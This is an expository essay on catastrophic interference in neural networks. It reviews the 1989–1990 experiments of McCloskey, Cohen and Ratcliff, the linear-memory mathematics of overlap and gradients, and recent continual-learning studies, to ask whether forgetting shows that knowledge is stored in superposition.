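# Catastrophic interference as evidence that neural networks store knowledge in superposition

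## What does it mean to store many things in the same weights?

Catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, is the abrupt and near-total loss of performance on earlier material when a neural network trains on new material alone. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 in a network that lost one set of addition facts while learning another. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviewed the first decade of work on the problem and repeated the original explanation that these networks store everything they learn in a single set of shared weights, which helps them generalize but also allows new training to disrupt old knowledge.

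Nobody directly observes a network storing many items in the same weights. Researchers infer it from behaviour, meaning what the network gets right before and after further training. How well the behaviour supports that inference depends on what it means for items to share weights, and researchers have used the idea less precisely than the argument requires.

### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight, which may be positive or negative. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight on the connection between them, adds up the products, and usually passes the total through a simple function, such as one that squeezes it to between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia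 of Philosophy's *Connectionism* sorts the units into input units, which receive the problem; output units, which give the answer; and hidden units, which lie in between. A row of hidden units is a hidden layer. The activations across a layer at a given moment form a vector called an activation pattern, and the weights between two layers form a matrix.

All the units do much the same calculation, so a network that can read English aloud differs from one that can't mainly in its weights. The network's long-term knowledge has to be in the weights because they stay the same between inputs, while activation patterns change with every new input.

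Training sets these weights, usually starting from random values. The network receives an example and produces an output, and a program compares that output with the correct one. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for each weight, whether increasing it slightly would raise or lower the error, and by how much. Gradient descent uses this information to move every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After thousands of rounds, the outputs may be right. Nobody decides which weights will hold which fact, and the results are often not what an engineer would have chosen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, developed two characteristic patterns of activity, one for vowels and one for consonants. Each pattern ran across all the hidden units, and neither category had a hidden unit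 of its own.

### Traces that add up

The clearest early account of memory in such a system comes from psychology. In the early 1980s psychologists were arguing over whether people store general prototypes (the typical dog) or a separate record of every experience (this dog, that dog). *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) proposed a memory that does some of both. In this model, each experience leaves a trace, which is a set of small changes to the connection weights. The model adds each new trace to the weights already there, so the memory contains only a composite of the traces.

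McClelland and Rumelhart's smallest demonstration uses a module of eight units, each connected to all the others. A pattern is a string of eight inputs, each +1 or −1. The module learns by the delta rule, which compares the input a unit gets from outside with the input it gets from the other units and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. After ten presentations of one pattern, the units' activations in response to it had risen from 0.5 to 0.7, and the module could complete the pattern when given only part of it. McClelland and Rumelhart then taught the same module a second pattern. The resulting weights were the sum of the weights for the two patterns, and the response to the first pattern was still 0.7.

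Where both patterns contributed a weight of the same sign, the connection's weight doubled. Where the signs were opposite, the contributions cancelled and the weight ended at zero, as happened at 32 of the 56 connections. Someone inspecting one of those zeros could not tell that both patterns had affected it, yet the module recalls both.

The first pattern was unchanged because the two patterns were as dissimilar as possible. A larger simulation, with 24 units, included similar patterns. The module received distorted versions of a dog, a cat and a bagel, each paired with a name. The dog and cat pictures were correlated at 0.5, while the bagel was unrelated to either. After fifty rounds, each name retrieved the right picture and each picture the right name, with no visible contamination of the cat pattern by the dog pattern. So shared weights can hold similar items too. But the simulation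 presented the three items in rotation, which let the delta rule keep correcting any confusion between them, and McCloskey and Cohen later removed that rotation.

Adding traces together can also lose information. In another run, McClelland and Rumelhart showed the module fifty different dogs, each with its own random name. It learned the typical dog very well, better than any particular one, but it learned no link between the typical dog and any of the names. The names had gone into the same weights as everything else, and since no two were alike, their traces did not reinforce one another.

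### Shared is not the same as spread out

"Distributed" was the usual word for networks like these, and it covered at least two ideas. The philosopher Tim van Gelder's doctoral thesis, *Distributed Representation* (1989), argues that the essence of distribution is superposition, where the same resources represent many contents at once. Van Gelder explicitly includes the case of many associations encoded in one set of weights. A later chapter, "What is the 'D' in 'PDP'?" (1991), contrasts superposition with a weaker idea, the merely "extended" representation, which uses many units for each item. A mental image is extended in this sense if it takes up a stretch of cortex, though few people would call it distributed in the way a network's knowledge is. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations* gives a useful account of the argument.

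Suppose a network has three hundred weights and three facts to store. It could give each fact a hundred weights of its own, so that every fact is spread over many weights but no weight serves two facts. This is localist storage, in which each item has its own weights or units. In the strictest version, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation, each item has a single unit. The network could instead use all three hundred weights for all three facts, which is superposed storage.

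Destroying a single weight doesn't erase a whole fact in either arrangement, because each fact is stored across many weights. Resistance to damage is therefore evidence that facts are spread out, but not that they share weights. Adding a fourth fact is a better test, because it may damage the first three if it has to use the same three hundred weights, but not if it gets its own.

Van Gelder accepted that superposition comes in degrees, since some weights may serve many items and others only a few. Neural networks can differ in how much they use superposition, so each trained network has to be tested. LibreTexts describes an experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), who trained a network on a logic problem and then removed its sixteen hidden units one at a time. The more local a unit's role, the more severe and specific the damage from removing it.

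Storing items in the same weights is useful partly because what a network learns about one thing carries over to similar things without any extra mechanism. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. Because the network represents gorillas with a similar pattern, the same weight changes make it more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. People call this effect generalization when the prediction is a sensible guess, and interference when the items are unrelated.

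### The simplest formula

Shared storage has a compact mathematical form, which predates all of this work. Kohonen (1972) and Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, described versions of it in the same year. Each item is a pair of patterns. The key, **k**, is the activity pattern that cues the item, and the value, **v**, is the pattern that the network should return. To store a pair, multiply every entry of the value by every entry of the key. The products fill a matrix, written **vk**ᵀ. To store *n* pairs, add up their matrices:

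W = **v**₁**k**₁ᵀ + **v**₂**k**₂ᵀ + … + **v**ₙ**k**ₙᵀ

Each weight in W is thus a sum of *n* terms, one from each item. The network stores only the total, much as a bank balance does not list the separate deposits.

To recall item *j*, present its key, which means multiplying W by **k**ⱼ:

W**k**ⱼ = (**k**ⱼ·**k**ⱼ)**v**ⱼ + the sum, over every other item *i*, of (**k**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ)**v**ᵢ

The dot stands for the inner product, found by multiplying two patterns entry by entry and adding the results. So the network returns the correct value, scaled by a constant, plus some of every other stored value. The amount of each other value depends on the overlap between its key and the key presented, which is their inner product. If the overlap is zero, the keys are orthogonal and that item contributes nothing. Anderson treated these unwanted contributions as noise and calculated how strong the signal would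 be relative to it.

Perfect recall is possible even when the keys are not orthogonal. Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973), in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, showed that a different matrix from the plain sum can recall every item exactly, with no crosstalk, provided that the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted combination of the others. This condition limits the number of items to the number of entries in a key.

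The formula is still a fair guide to real networks, even though they have several layers and don't store finished pairs in a single step. When gradient descent takes a step on one example, it changes the weights of an ordinary fully connected layer by, again, a product of two patterns, an error signal and the activity coming into the layer. Training adds many such products to the same matrix.

This formula describes a superposition of knowledge in the weights, which persists whatever the input is. Current research on language models also uses "superposition" to describe how features are represented in the activations. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses this second kind, in which a layer uses combinations of its units to represent more features (such as a colour or a shape) than it has units.

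### Two ways for an item to be separable

Hinton and colleagues write that each connection strength helps to store many patterns, so it is "impossible to point to a particular place" where one memory is. That is true of the sum above. It means that items which share all their weights can't be separated by location, but it doesn't rule out separating them in another sense.

An item is separable by location if it has weights that other items do not use. Localist storage guarantees this, so changing an item only requires finding its weights and changing them.

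An item is separable by direction if some change to the shared weights alters it without changing the outputs for other items. The full list of weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. Changing a single weight moves the point along one axis, and changing several weights in fixed proportions moves it along a slanting line. Any item that is separable by location is also separable by direction, since one can move along the axes of the weights that belong to it alone, but not every item that is separable by direction is separable by location.

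This follows from the formula. If the key of the item we want to change isn't a combination of the other keys, we can subtract the part that they could jointly supply, which leaves a pattern **u** that is orthogonal to all of them. We can then add **du**ᵀ to the weights, where **d** is the desired change in the output. Every other output stays exactly the same because the other keys have zero overlap with **u**. The chosen item's key does overlap with **u**, so its output shifts in the direction of **d**. This change may alter every weight in the matrix, including all those the other items depend on, without affecting their outputs. Similarly, no connection in the eight-unit module belongs to the first pattern alone, but subtracting that pattern's trace from the composite would leave just the weights for the second.

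Some items are separable in neither sense. Suppose one key is the sum of two others. In a linear memory, its output is then always the sum of their outputs, whatever the weights, so nobody can change it without changing at least one of the others. Once there are more items than a key has entries, some keys must be weighted sums of others. This algebra is no longer exact in networks with several layers, because the keys themselves depend on earlier weights and the units' responses are not linear. Experiments are needed to determine whether a harmless change exists for a given fact in such a network, and whether anyone can find it.

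In *Superpositional connectionism*, Andy Clark (1993) argued that two systems can give the same answers while storing knowledge quite differently, and that the difference hardly shows while they are solving a problem. The effects of superposition appear during learning, most of all when a system goes on to train on something new. On this view, the catastrophic interference McCloskey and Cohen reported is evidence of how the network stores knowledge. Some philosophers have taken shared storage to mean that no part of a network holds any particular belief.

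Catastrophic interference does not by itself establish that a network stores knowledge in superposition. When old answers vanish after new training, the training has evidently changed something those answers relied on. It may have erased the old items, or it may have left them in the weights, where the old cues no longer retrieve them. Even if the items are gone, gradient descent took only one path through the space of weights, and another path might have taught the new material without erasing the old.

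## What did the experiments of 1989 and 1990 find?

### The addition facts

McCloskey and Cohen's first experiment used a small network that did arithmetic. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network from a prepublication copy of the work and describe its design in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Every unit in one layer fed every unit in the next, for a total of 2,600 weights. Twelve input units coded the first number in a problem, twelve coded the second, and four indicated whether to add, subtract, multiply or divide. Half of the output units gave the tens digit of the answer and half gave the ones digit.

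Each digit activated three neighbouring units in its group of twelve, and consecutive digits shared two of those three. The inputs for 1+5 and 2+5 therefore shared five of their six active digit units, although the network had to output 6 for one and 7 for the other.

McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on 17 "ones" facts (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 passes through the set. They then trained it only on 17 "twos" facts (2+1 through 2+9, and 1+2 through 9+2), testing it on the ones as they went.

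At the end of the first stage, the network answered all the ones correctly. After one pass through the twos, it got 57% of the ones right, and after two passes, 30%. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* reports that accuracy on the ones then fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth. The network even got 1+2 and 2+1 badly wrong at the start of the new training, although both problems were also in the twos set and it was still being trained on them.

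These percentages depend on what counts as a correct answer, since the output is a row of 24 numbers between 0 and 1 and never matches the target exactly. Hetherington and Seidenberg describe a "best match" rule, under which a program compares the output with the pattern for every possible answer and marks the response correct if the right answer is the closest. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* instead describes a rule under which every output unit has to be within 0.5 of its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg were following McCloskey and Cohen's procedure, so their version is probably the right one for this experiment. It is also usually more forgiving, because a response can be correct even if one unit is far off. If the network scored close to zero under that rule, its old answers had degraded so much that its output for almost every ones problem was closer to the pattern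 for a wrong number than to the pattern for the right one.

The result held up when Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the experiment, averaging over five runs instead of McCloskey and Cohen's two. They removed the overlap between the sets, leaving 16 problems in each. The average number of correct answers to the ones problems fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos problems, and to 2.8 after five. In further runs, the network still got about an eighth of the ones problems right after forty passes.

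### The word lists

A model of human memory should forget some of what it learns, as people do. For their second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen therefore copied a 1959 study of people by the psychologists Barnes and Underwood. Participants in that study learned a list of pairs, each a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as *dax* and *regal*. They then learned a second list that paired the same syllables with different adjectives. At various points during the second list, the experimenters asked them for the adjectives from the first.

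McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the same task. One group of input units represented the syllable, and another represented the "list context", an arbitrary pattern indicating which list to answer from. The context units gave the network all the information it needed to distinguish the lists. Without them, the task would be impossible because the same input would need two different outputs.

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, print the human and network curves side by side. People lost the first list gradually, and still recalled more than half of it once their learning of the second had levelled off. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it got any of the second right. Later in training, when McCloskey and Cohen asked the network for a word from the first list, its output tended to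 resemble the word from the second.

McCloskey and Cohen tried several changes to keep the network from forgetting the first list. They varied the number of hidden units and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They kept training the network on the first list well after it had mastered it. They changed the output targets from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0 and 1. They also froze some of the connection weights so that training on the second list could not change them. None of these changes brought the interference close to the human level.

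Of these changes, freezing weights comes closest to testing whether the first list had its own location in the network. If the frozen weights alone had stored the list, freezing them should have protected it. It didn't, which suggests that they did not store it alone, although a better choice of weights might have worked.

The size of the network doesn't seem to explain the result either. Hetherington and Seidenberg got much the same result on the addition problems with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units. They also saw a milder form of interference in a much larger model, which had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words. Training it repeatedly on the word PINT made its pronunciation of TINT worse. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that deep networks still tend to forget what they learned earlier when they train on something new.

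### Learning everything together

McCloskey and Cohen also ran a control that matters more than all of these changes. They trained networks "concurrently", with every problem available from the start and presented in random order. Under this training, the arithmetic network learned all the sums of two digits from 1 to 9, including the ones and twos. It also learned the products. In the second experiment, a network trained concurrently on both word lists gave correct answers for both.

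The control shows that the network had enough weights to hold the ones and the twos at the same time, and that its overlapping codes for digits did not make the two sets incompatible, because at least one setting of the weights gives the right answers to both sets. Training on the twos alone moved the network to a different setting, which worked for the twos but not for the ones. The control doesn't establish how far the shared solution was from the weights the network had after learning the ones, or whether any small adjustment could have added the twos safely.

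The control also helps explain why researchers took so long to notice the problem. Hetherington and Seidenberg point out that most earlier simulations had used concurrent training. The pronunciation network NETtalk had all its words available throughout training, and McClelland and Rumelhart trained their network on dog, cat and bagel in rotation. Such schedules keep repairing the damage, so the finished network shows very little interference.

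Researchers already knew about interference. It appears in the formula for a linear memory, where Anderson had treated it as noise. McCloskey and Cohen called the disruption of old knowledge a recognised feature of these models, but complained that people sometimes described it as "mild and/or readily avoided". They suggested that this was perhaps why it had received so little attention. The experiments found surprisingly large interference when training no longer included the old items.

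### Was the training unfair?

Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted the result but thought that McCloskey and Cohen had overstated its importance. Children's practice sheets mix new problems with old ones, so children still see the ones after they start on the twos. In Hetherington and Seidenberg's view, training a network on all the ones and then only on the twos is as unrealistic as showing it everything at once.

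They tested a schedule in between. Training began with the ones problems alone, then added the twos, threes and fours in turn while the number of ones fell. The last stage added the fives and dropped the ones. After 2,730 further trials without any ones problems, the network still answered 91% of them correctly.

That figure is much higher than McCloskey and Cohen's zero. But much of the last stage consisted of problems the network had already met, so the errors, and the weight changes they caused, were probably small. The result shows that a network can keep facts it no longer practises, at least once it has learned them alongside similar ones, but not that it could absorb a large block of unfamiliar material without losing what it had already learned.

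The complaint about realism is also much stronger against the first experiment than the second. Barnes and Underwood's participants learned their lists in strict blocks, one after the other, and still remembered about half of the first list. Hetherington and Seidenberg come close to conceding this when they note that laboratory tests of recognition memory do involve strict sequences of unrelated items, and that networks simulate these tests poorly. They also question whether the network had completely lost the old facts, because it relearned them faster than it learned new ones (an effect called savings).

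### Ratcliff's recognition networks

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem independently of McCloskey and Cohen. He simulated recognition tests, in which a person studies a series of items and later has to say whether a given item was among them. His simulations used encoder networks, which learn to reproduce their input at their output. If training has worked, the network should reproduce the items it has studied more accurately than new ones, and the difference can serve as a measure of recognition.

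Ratcliff trained the networks on items in sequence and found two problems, the first of which was rapid forgetting. Even one learning trial on new material caused a substantial loss of well-learned items, and the output for an old item was often a blend of old and new. Items learned as a group held up better than items learned one at a time, but the loss was still heavy. This happened in both small and large networks, and adding hidden units did not eliminate it.

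The second problem concerned telling studied items from new ones. People get better at this as they study more, but in Ratcliff's networks the ability either declined with further learning or rose and fell irregularly. A likely reason is that a network with enough practice at copying becomes good at copying in general. It can then accurately reproduce inputs it has never seen, so an accurate copy no longer shows that an item is familiar.

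In this second failure, the network lacks a usable record of which items it was trained on, much as the module that saw fifty dogs learned none of their names. It may still reproduce the old items well. This failure also comes from adding everything into the same weights, but it is separate from catastrophic forgetting because it arises from generalization and would remain a problem even if the old items survived intact.

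Ratcliff tried several repairs, including a model that started with some memories already in place and another that added information about context. One variant had extra output units to signal whether an item was old or new, but these came to respond to everything. None solved the two problems. Ratcliff concluded that these problems limit what such networks can explain about human memory and their use in any task where the material does not all arrive at once.

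### From lost answers to shared weights

McCloskey and Cohen drew three conclusions. At least some interference will occur whenever new learning alters weights involved in representing old learning. The disruption increases with the amount of new learning. In backpropagation networks, the interference is catastrophic when training is sequential, but not when it is concurrent. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* reports that McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff all pointed to the single set of shared weights as the underlying cause.

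The conclusions about the amount of new learning and the order of training summarise what the experiments measured. The claim about weights that represent old learning is an inference, because McCloskey and Cohen measured the network's answers and did not identify which weights represented the ones facts.

Training a simulated network changes only its weights and an adjustable constant in each unit, which works like another weight, so the changes that taught the network the twos must have spoiled its answers to the ones. Every answer also passes through the same 1,200 connections between the hidden and output layers, so the facts share at least some connections. But a connection can take part in an answer without affecting it much. The experiments therefore don't show how widely the network spread any particular fact, or how much the twos came to depend on the same weights as the ones.

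The case of orthogonal keys in a linear memory already showed that the claim about weights is too strong as a general law. The concurrent control also counts against the idea that sharing connections is enough to cause the damage, because the network used the same connections for the ones and the twos and retained both. Catastrophic interference required a period of training on new material alone, and the close similarity between the two sets of problems may have made it worse.

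A more direct test of whether overlap causes the interference would keep the order of training fixed and vary how much the network's internal patterns for different items overlap. Researchers began doing something like this around 1990, when they looked for codes that would reduce the overlap.

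## Why does new learning damage old knowledge?

For a simple enough network, a short calculation shows exactly how much one training step damages an old answer. It also separates whether items share weights from whether their keys overlap, which are easy to confuse.

### One step of learning

Take a network with a single layer of weights, **w**, and one output. It already answers item 1 correctly, and now it trains on item 2. Its output for an item is the inner product of the weights with the item's key, so its current answer to item 2 is **w**·**k**₂. Subtracting this answer from the target gives the error, e₂. The delta rule, which McClelland and Rumelhart used in their eight-unit module, then changes the weights by

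Δ**w** = η e₂ **k**₂

where η is the learning rate. Each weight moves in proportion to its input, and a weight with zero input stays where it is.

Item 1 still has the same key, so its output shifts by the inner product of this change with **k**₁:

change in output for item 1 = η × e₂ × (**k**₁·**k**₂)

The shift equals the learning rate times the error on the new item times the overlap of the two keys. In a network with several outputs, each output shifts by the same formula, using its own error.

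The formula doesn't include item 1's target, so the step doesn't depend on whether the old answer was right. A lower learning rate makes each step less harmful, but the network then needs more steps to learn item 2, which is probably why McCloskey and Cohen gained so little by varying the rate. The step leaves item 1 undamaged only if the network already gets item 2 right or if the keys don't overlap.

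### Two items in two weights

Suppose the network has two weights, both starting at zero. Item 1 has the key (1, 0) and the target 1. Item 2 has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the target −1. Both keys have length 1, so a single step at a learning rate of 1 corrects an item's error completely.

The network first answers 0 to item 1, an error of 1, and the step changes the weights to (1, 0). It then answers 0.6 to item 2, an error of −1.6, so the next step adds −1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) and changes the weights to (0.04, −1.28). Item 2 is now correct, since 0.6 × 0.04 − 0.8 × 1.28 = −1, but recall of item 1 has fallen from 1 to 0.04. The formula gives the same change, 1 × −1.6 × 0.6 = −0.96.

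The network had enough capacity for both items, since the weights (1, −2) give 1 for item 1 and 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 for item 2. The order of training caused the forgetting. Just one more round of training on item 1 and then item 2 would bring recall of item 1 back up to 0.65.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, build their analysis on the known property that gradient descent, in a linear model with more weights than it needs, ends at the nearest weights that fit the current data. A whole line of settings fits item 2. The nearest point on that line is 1.6 units from (1, 0), while (1, −2), which also preserves item 1, is 2 units away. Training on item 2 ends at the nearer point because both fit item 2 equally well and item 1 is no longer in the data.

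If we repeat the exercise with the keys (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707) and the same targets, item 1 takes the weights to (0.707, 0.707). The answer to item 2 is then 0, the error is −1, and the step adds (−0.707, 0.707), so the weights end at (0, 1.41). Learning item 2 has reduced the first weight to zero and doubled the second, yet the answer to item 1 is still 0.707 × 1.41 = 1 because the keys have zero overlap.

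Interference depends on overlap, and shared weights alone do not produce it. In the harmless example, both items use both weights. The items share less in the damaging example, where item 1 doesn't use the second weight at all, so item 2 could have been stored there without affecting item 1.

### From keys to gradients

In a network with hidden layers, the gradient replaces the fixed key in describing how an item's output depends on the weights. An item's gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the item's output would change if that weight rose slightly. In the single-layer network above, the gradient is the key. When the network takes a small training step on a new item, an old item's output changes by approximately the learning rate times the error on the new item times the inner product of the two items' gradients. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022)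 derives a version of this formula for networks that sort inputs into classes, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to the fine-tuning of language models, though only to the first token (roughly, the first word) of the response.

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) uses the inner product of two inputs' gradients to measure how similar the inputs are to the network. The paper describes each entry in a gradient as an activation multiplied by the effect that the unit receiving it has on the output. Within an ordinary fully connected layer, the overlap of two gradients is therefore the overlap of the incoming activations multiplied by the overlap of the receiving units' effects on the output. If either overlap is zero, that layer contributes no interference.

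Researchers often track the loss, a measure of how wrong the answers are, instead of the output. One training step on new material changes the loss on old material by roughly minus the learning rate times the inner product of the gradients of the old and new losses. Learning the new material therefore improves the old answers if the gradients point the same way and worsens them if they point in opposite directions.

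Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested this on five small language models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, trained it on the ones it got wrong, and counted how many of the ones it had got right it then forgot. Among the old questions whose gradients opposed those of the new material, they compared the most strongly opposed third with the least opposed third. The largest model forgot 36% of the strongly opposed questions from a general-knowledge test and 0.9% of the weakly opposed ones. Most other combinations of model and test showed a similar contrast, but one model forgot nearly the same share of strongly and weakly opposed medical questions (12.6% and 11.1%).

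The inner product is a sum over weights, so Yang and colleagues could also identify which weights contributed to forgetting. Roughly half to three quarters of them did, and the rest counteracted it. When they froze the harmful weights and trained only the others, the largest model forgot none of its old general-knowledge answers, compared with 193 under ordinary fine-tuning, and it learned 189 new ones instead of 127. This shows that the weights could have been changed in a much less harmful direction than the one ordinary training took. However, they chose which weights to freeze using the same old questions on which they measured forgetting, so the model may still have lost other knowledge.

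The loss version of the formula misses damage to material that is already well learned. After the two-weight network trains on item 1, its error there is zero, so the gradient of its loss is zero too. The formula then predicts no damage from any step, although recall is about to fall to 0.04. At this point, the damage depends on curvature, meaning how steeply the old loss climbs as the weights move away from their best setting. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that an estimate from gradients alone captured little of the forgetting in deep networks, while one that included curvature followed it well, especially early in the new training.

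Peng and colleagues also found that learning a new task disproportionately changes a network's weights in the directions that most affect the old task, which the simple examples wouldn't suggest. A trained network is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, so a random change would mostly miss them. But nearly a tenth of the total weight change, measured by squared length, lay along the most sensitive 0.06% of directions. This kind of alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. It made forgetting about a thousand times worse than a random change of the same size would have.

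One explanation, proved for simplified networks without nonlinear units, is that training on the old task leaves the weight matrices strong in a few directions and weak in the rest. Signals that pass through several layers, forwards as activity or backwards as error, become concentrated in those few directions. Training on the new task therefore changes the weights most in the directions where changes do the most damage to the old task. This concentration doesn't occur in a single-layer network, but adding one hidden layer is enough to produce it. So two tasks whose data appear unrelated can still overlap inside a deep network.

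### Which tasks interfere most?

The one-step formula shows that interference can rise and then fall as two tasks become more alike. If two keys of length 1 have overlap *c*, and both items have the target 1, then after training on item 1 the network already outputs *c* for item 2. The remaining error is 1 − *c*, so training on item 2 then disturbs item 1 by *c*(1 − *c*). This disturbance is zero when the keys are orthogonal (*c* = 0) or identical (*c* = 1), and between these it is largest at *c* = 1/2.

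If the second target is −1 instead, the error becomes −(1 + *c*) and the damage becomes *c*(1 + *c*), which keeps growing as the keys become more alike. At an overlap of 0.96, recall of item 1 falls from 1 to −0.88. Similar keys are therefore safe only if their targets are also similar. McCloskey and Cohen's addition problems had similar inputs but different answers, so they were close to the harmful case. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* accordingly treats the similarity of input features and the similarity of readout patterns as separate quantities.

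Evron and colleagues prove a general version for linear models that learn two whole tasks, one after the other. They describe how the tasks are related by the angles between the spaces that their inputs span. The model is guaranteed not to forget, whatever the right answers are, only if every angle is 0° or 90°. After one pass through both tasks, worst-case forgetting is greatest at intermediate angles. The proof assumes that a single set of weights of limited size can fit both tasks, which rules out near-identical inputs with opposite answers. *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds the same peak in a related linear model if the model has enough spare weights.

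Deep networks behave in much the same way. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) trained image classifiers on one set of categories and then another. Their results at first seemed to conflict, because similarity between the old and new categories reduced forgetting in one experiment and increased it in another. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object forgot less if its next task was also about objects than if it was about animals. But a network trained first on two kinds of animal and two kinds of object together, and then on two more kinds of object, lost more accuracy on the old objects than on the animals.

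Ramasesh and colleagues argue that forgetting depends more on how the network represents the pictures than on the pictures themselves. A network trained only on objects has not had to represent animals differently, so its representations of every later task are fairly similar to those of the first, and the slightly less similar task causes more forgetting. A network that has had to separate animals from objects represents them differently enough to protect what it learned about one when it learns about the other. To test this idea, they blended the old task's images and labels with those of a dissimilar task in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst for the intermediate blends.

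If training on the new task changes only the last layer, the overlap between the old and new hidden patterns limits how much an old answer can change, so nothing is forgotten when the patterns are orthogonal. Overlap is necessary for forgetting in this model but not sufficient, because training again on the same data involves a great deal of overlap and does no harm.

### People and networks on the same task

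Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, gave people and networks the same sequence of lessons. Learners had to place six plants on a circular dial, once for summer and once for winter. Under a hidden rule, each plant's winter position was a fixed angle from its summer position, such as 120° clockwise. Learners then met six new plants. The angle stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for another (the Near group) and shifted by 180° for a third (the Far group). Finally, they went back to the original plants, with no feedback on their winter answers.

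Networks in the Near group adapted quickly to the new plants, but at the final test they applied the new rule to the old plants. Networks in the Far group learned the new rule more slowly and retained the old one. The groups differed because the hidden layer's activity patterns for the old and new plants lay in the same plane in the Near group, at an angle of 0°, and in separate planes at 90° in the Far group.

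Each plant had its own input unit, so the inputs did not overlap. Holton and colleagues point out that a network without a hidden layer could not have transferred anything from one plant to another. All the overlap that caused interference came from the patterns that training had built in the hidden layer.

Reversing the rule is harmless, even though opposite targets were so destructive in the two-weight network, probably because of the geometry of the task. A complete answer consists of a summer position and a winter position. Turning the rule by 180° leaves the summer position unchanged and flips the winter position. The agreement on one cancels the disagreement on the other, so the two sets of answers are orthogonal, and "far" here means unrelated rather than opposite.

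People showed the same trade-off, though less clearly. The Near group learned the new rule faster than the Far group and was more likely to misapply it to the old plants later. But just under half of the Near group, whom Holton and colleagues call lumpers, used the new rule at the final test, while the rest, the splitters, went back to the old one. Lumpers were more accurate than splitters on a plant whose winter position they had never been shown (81% against 69%), but worse at remembering the individual summer positions and at recalling whether they had met a plant in the first or second half of the study.

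Holton and colleagues reproduced both types by changing the size of a network's starting weights. Networks that started with small weights put the old and new plants in almost the same plane, half a degree apart, and always switched to the new rule. Networks that started with large weights kept the planes about 75° apart and switched only a fifth of the time. Both groups of networks had the same lessons and number of weights. The evidence from people is behavioural, and nobody measured overlap in their brains. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, which studied brains as well as a network, also reports interference when the dimensions of two tasks were similar but not identical.

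### What happens to the features

Overlap predicts how much an answer will change, but an old answer can go wrong for different reasons inside the network. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) try to describe these reasons in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. They assume that a layer represents each feature of the input, such as yellowness or a curve, as a direction in its activity. The layer's activity pattern is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Later parts of the network recover a feature by taking the inner product of this activity with a readout vector.

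New training can do two things to a feature's direction. It can rotate it, or it can change its length, and Masip and colleagues call a loss of length fading. Either change may reduce the feature's capacity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the feature has a dimension to itself:

capacity of feature *i* = (**φ**ᵢ·**φ**ᵢ)² ÷ the sum, over every feature *j*, of (**φ**ᵢ·**φ**ⱼ)²

where **φ**ᵢ is the vector for feature *i*. A feature that is orthogonal to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two features of length 1 with an inner product of 0.6 have a capacity of 0.74 each, and if one of them fades to half its length, its own capacity drops to 0.41. Without overlap, fading leaves capacity untouched until the feature vanishes altogether.

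When a feature loses capacity, its signal mixes with the signals of other features, and Masip and colleagues argue that later layers can't undo this. The alternative is readout misalignment, where the feature is still there and distinct, but its direction or length has changed, so the old readout no longer fits it. A new readout can then restore the answer.

They analysed a small model that learns one task after another, with separate readouts for each, to find out when each happens. The best case is two tasks that use entirely different features. The old features are then inactive during the new training, so their gradient is zero and they don't change. But weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, still makes these unused features fade. In the worst case, the tasks use the same features with conflicting meanings, so that what counted for an answer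 now counts against it. Masip and colleagues also single out features that remain active in the new task but are useless for it. Training disturbs these features, and nothing in the new task preserves them.

Simulations with 80 features in 20 units mostly bore this out. With no shared features, forgetting was close to zero. With all features shared, the loss of accuracy (where 1 is total) was 0.33 when the old and new meanings conflicted and slightly higher, at 0.36, when the old features were merely useless. It was still 0.21 when the meanings agreed perfectly. Nearly all of that 0.21 came from misalignment, because the features had grown stronger with further practice and the old readouts no longer decoded them correctly. Adding layers increased forgetting throughout and caused some even between tasks with no features in common, consistent with Peng and colleagues' findings on depth.

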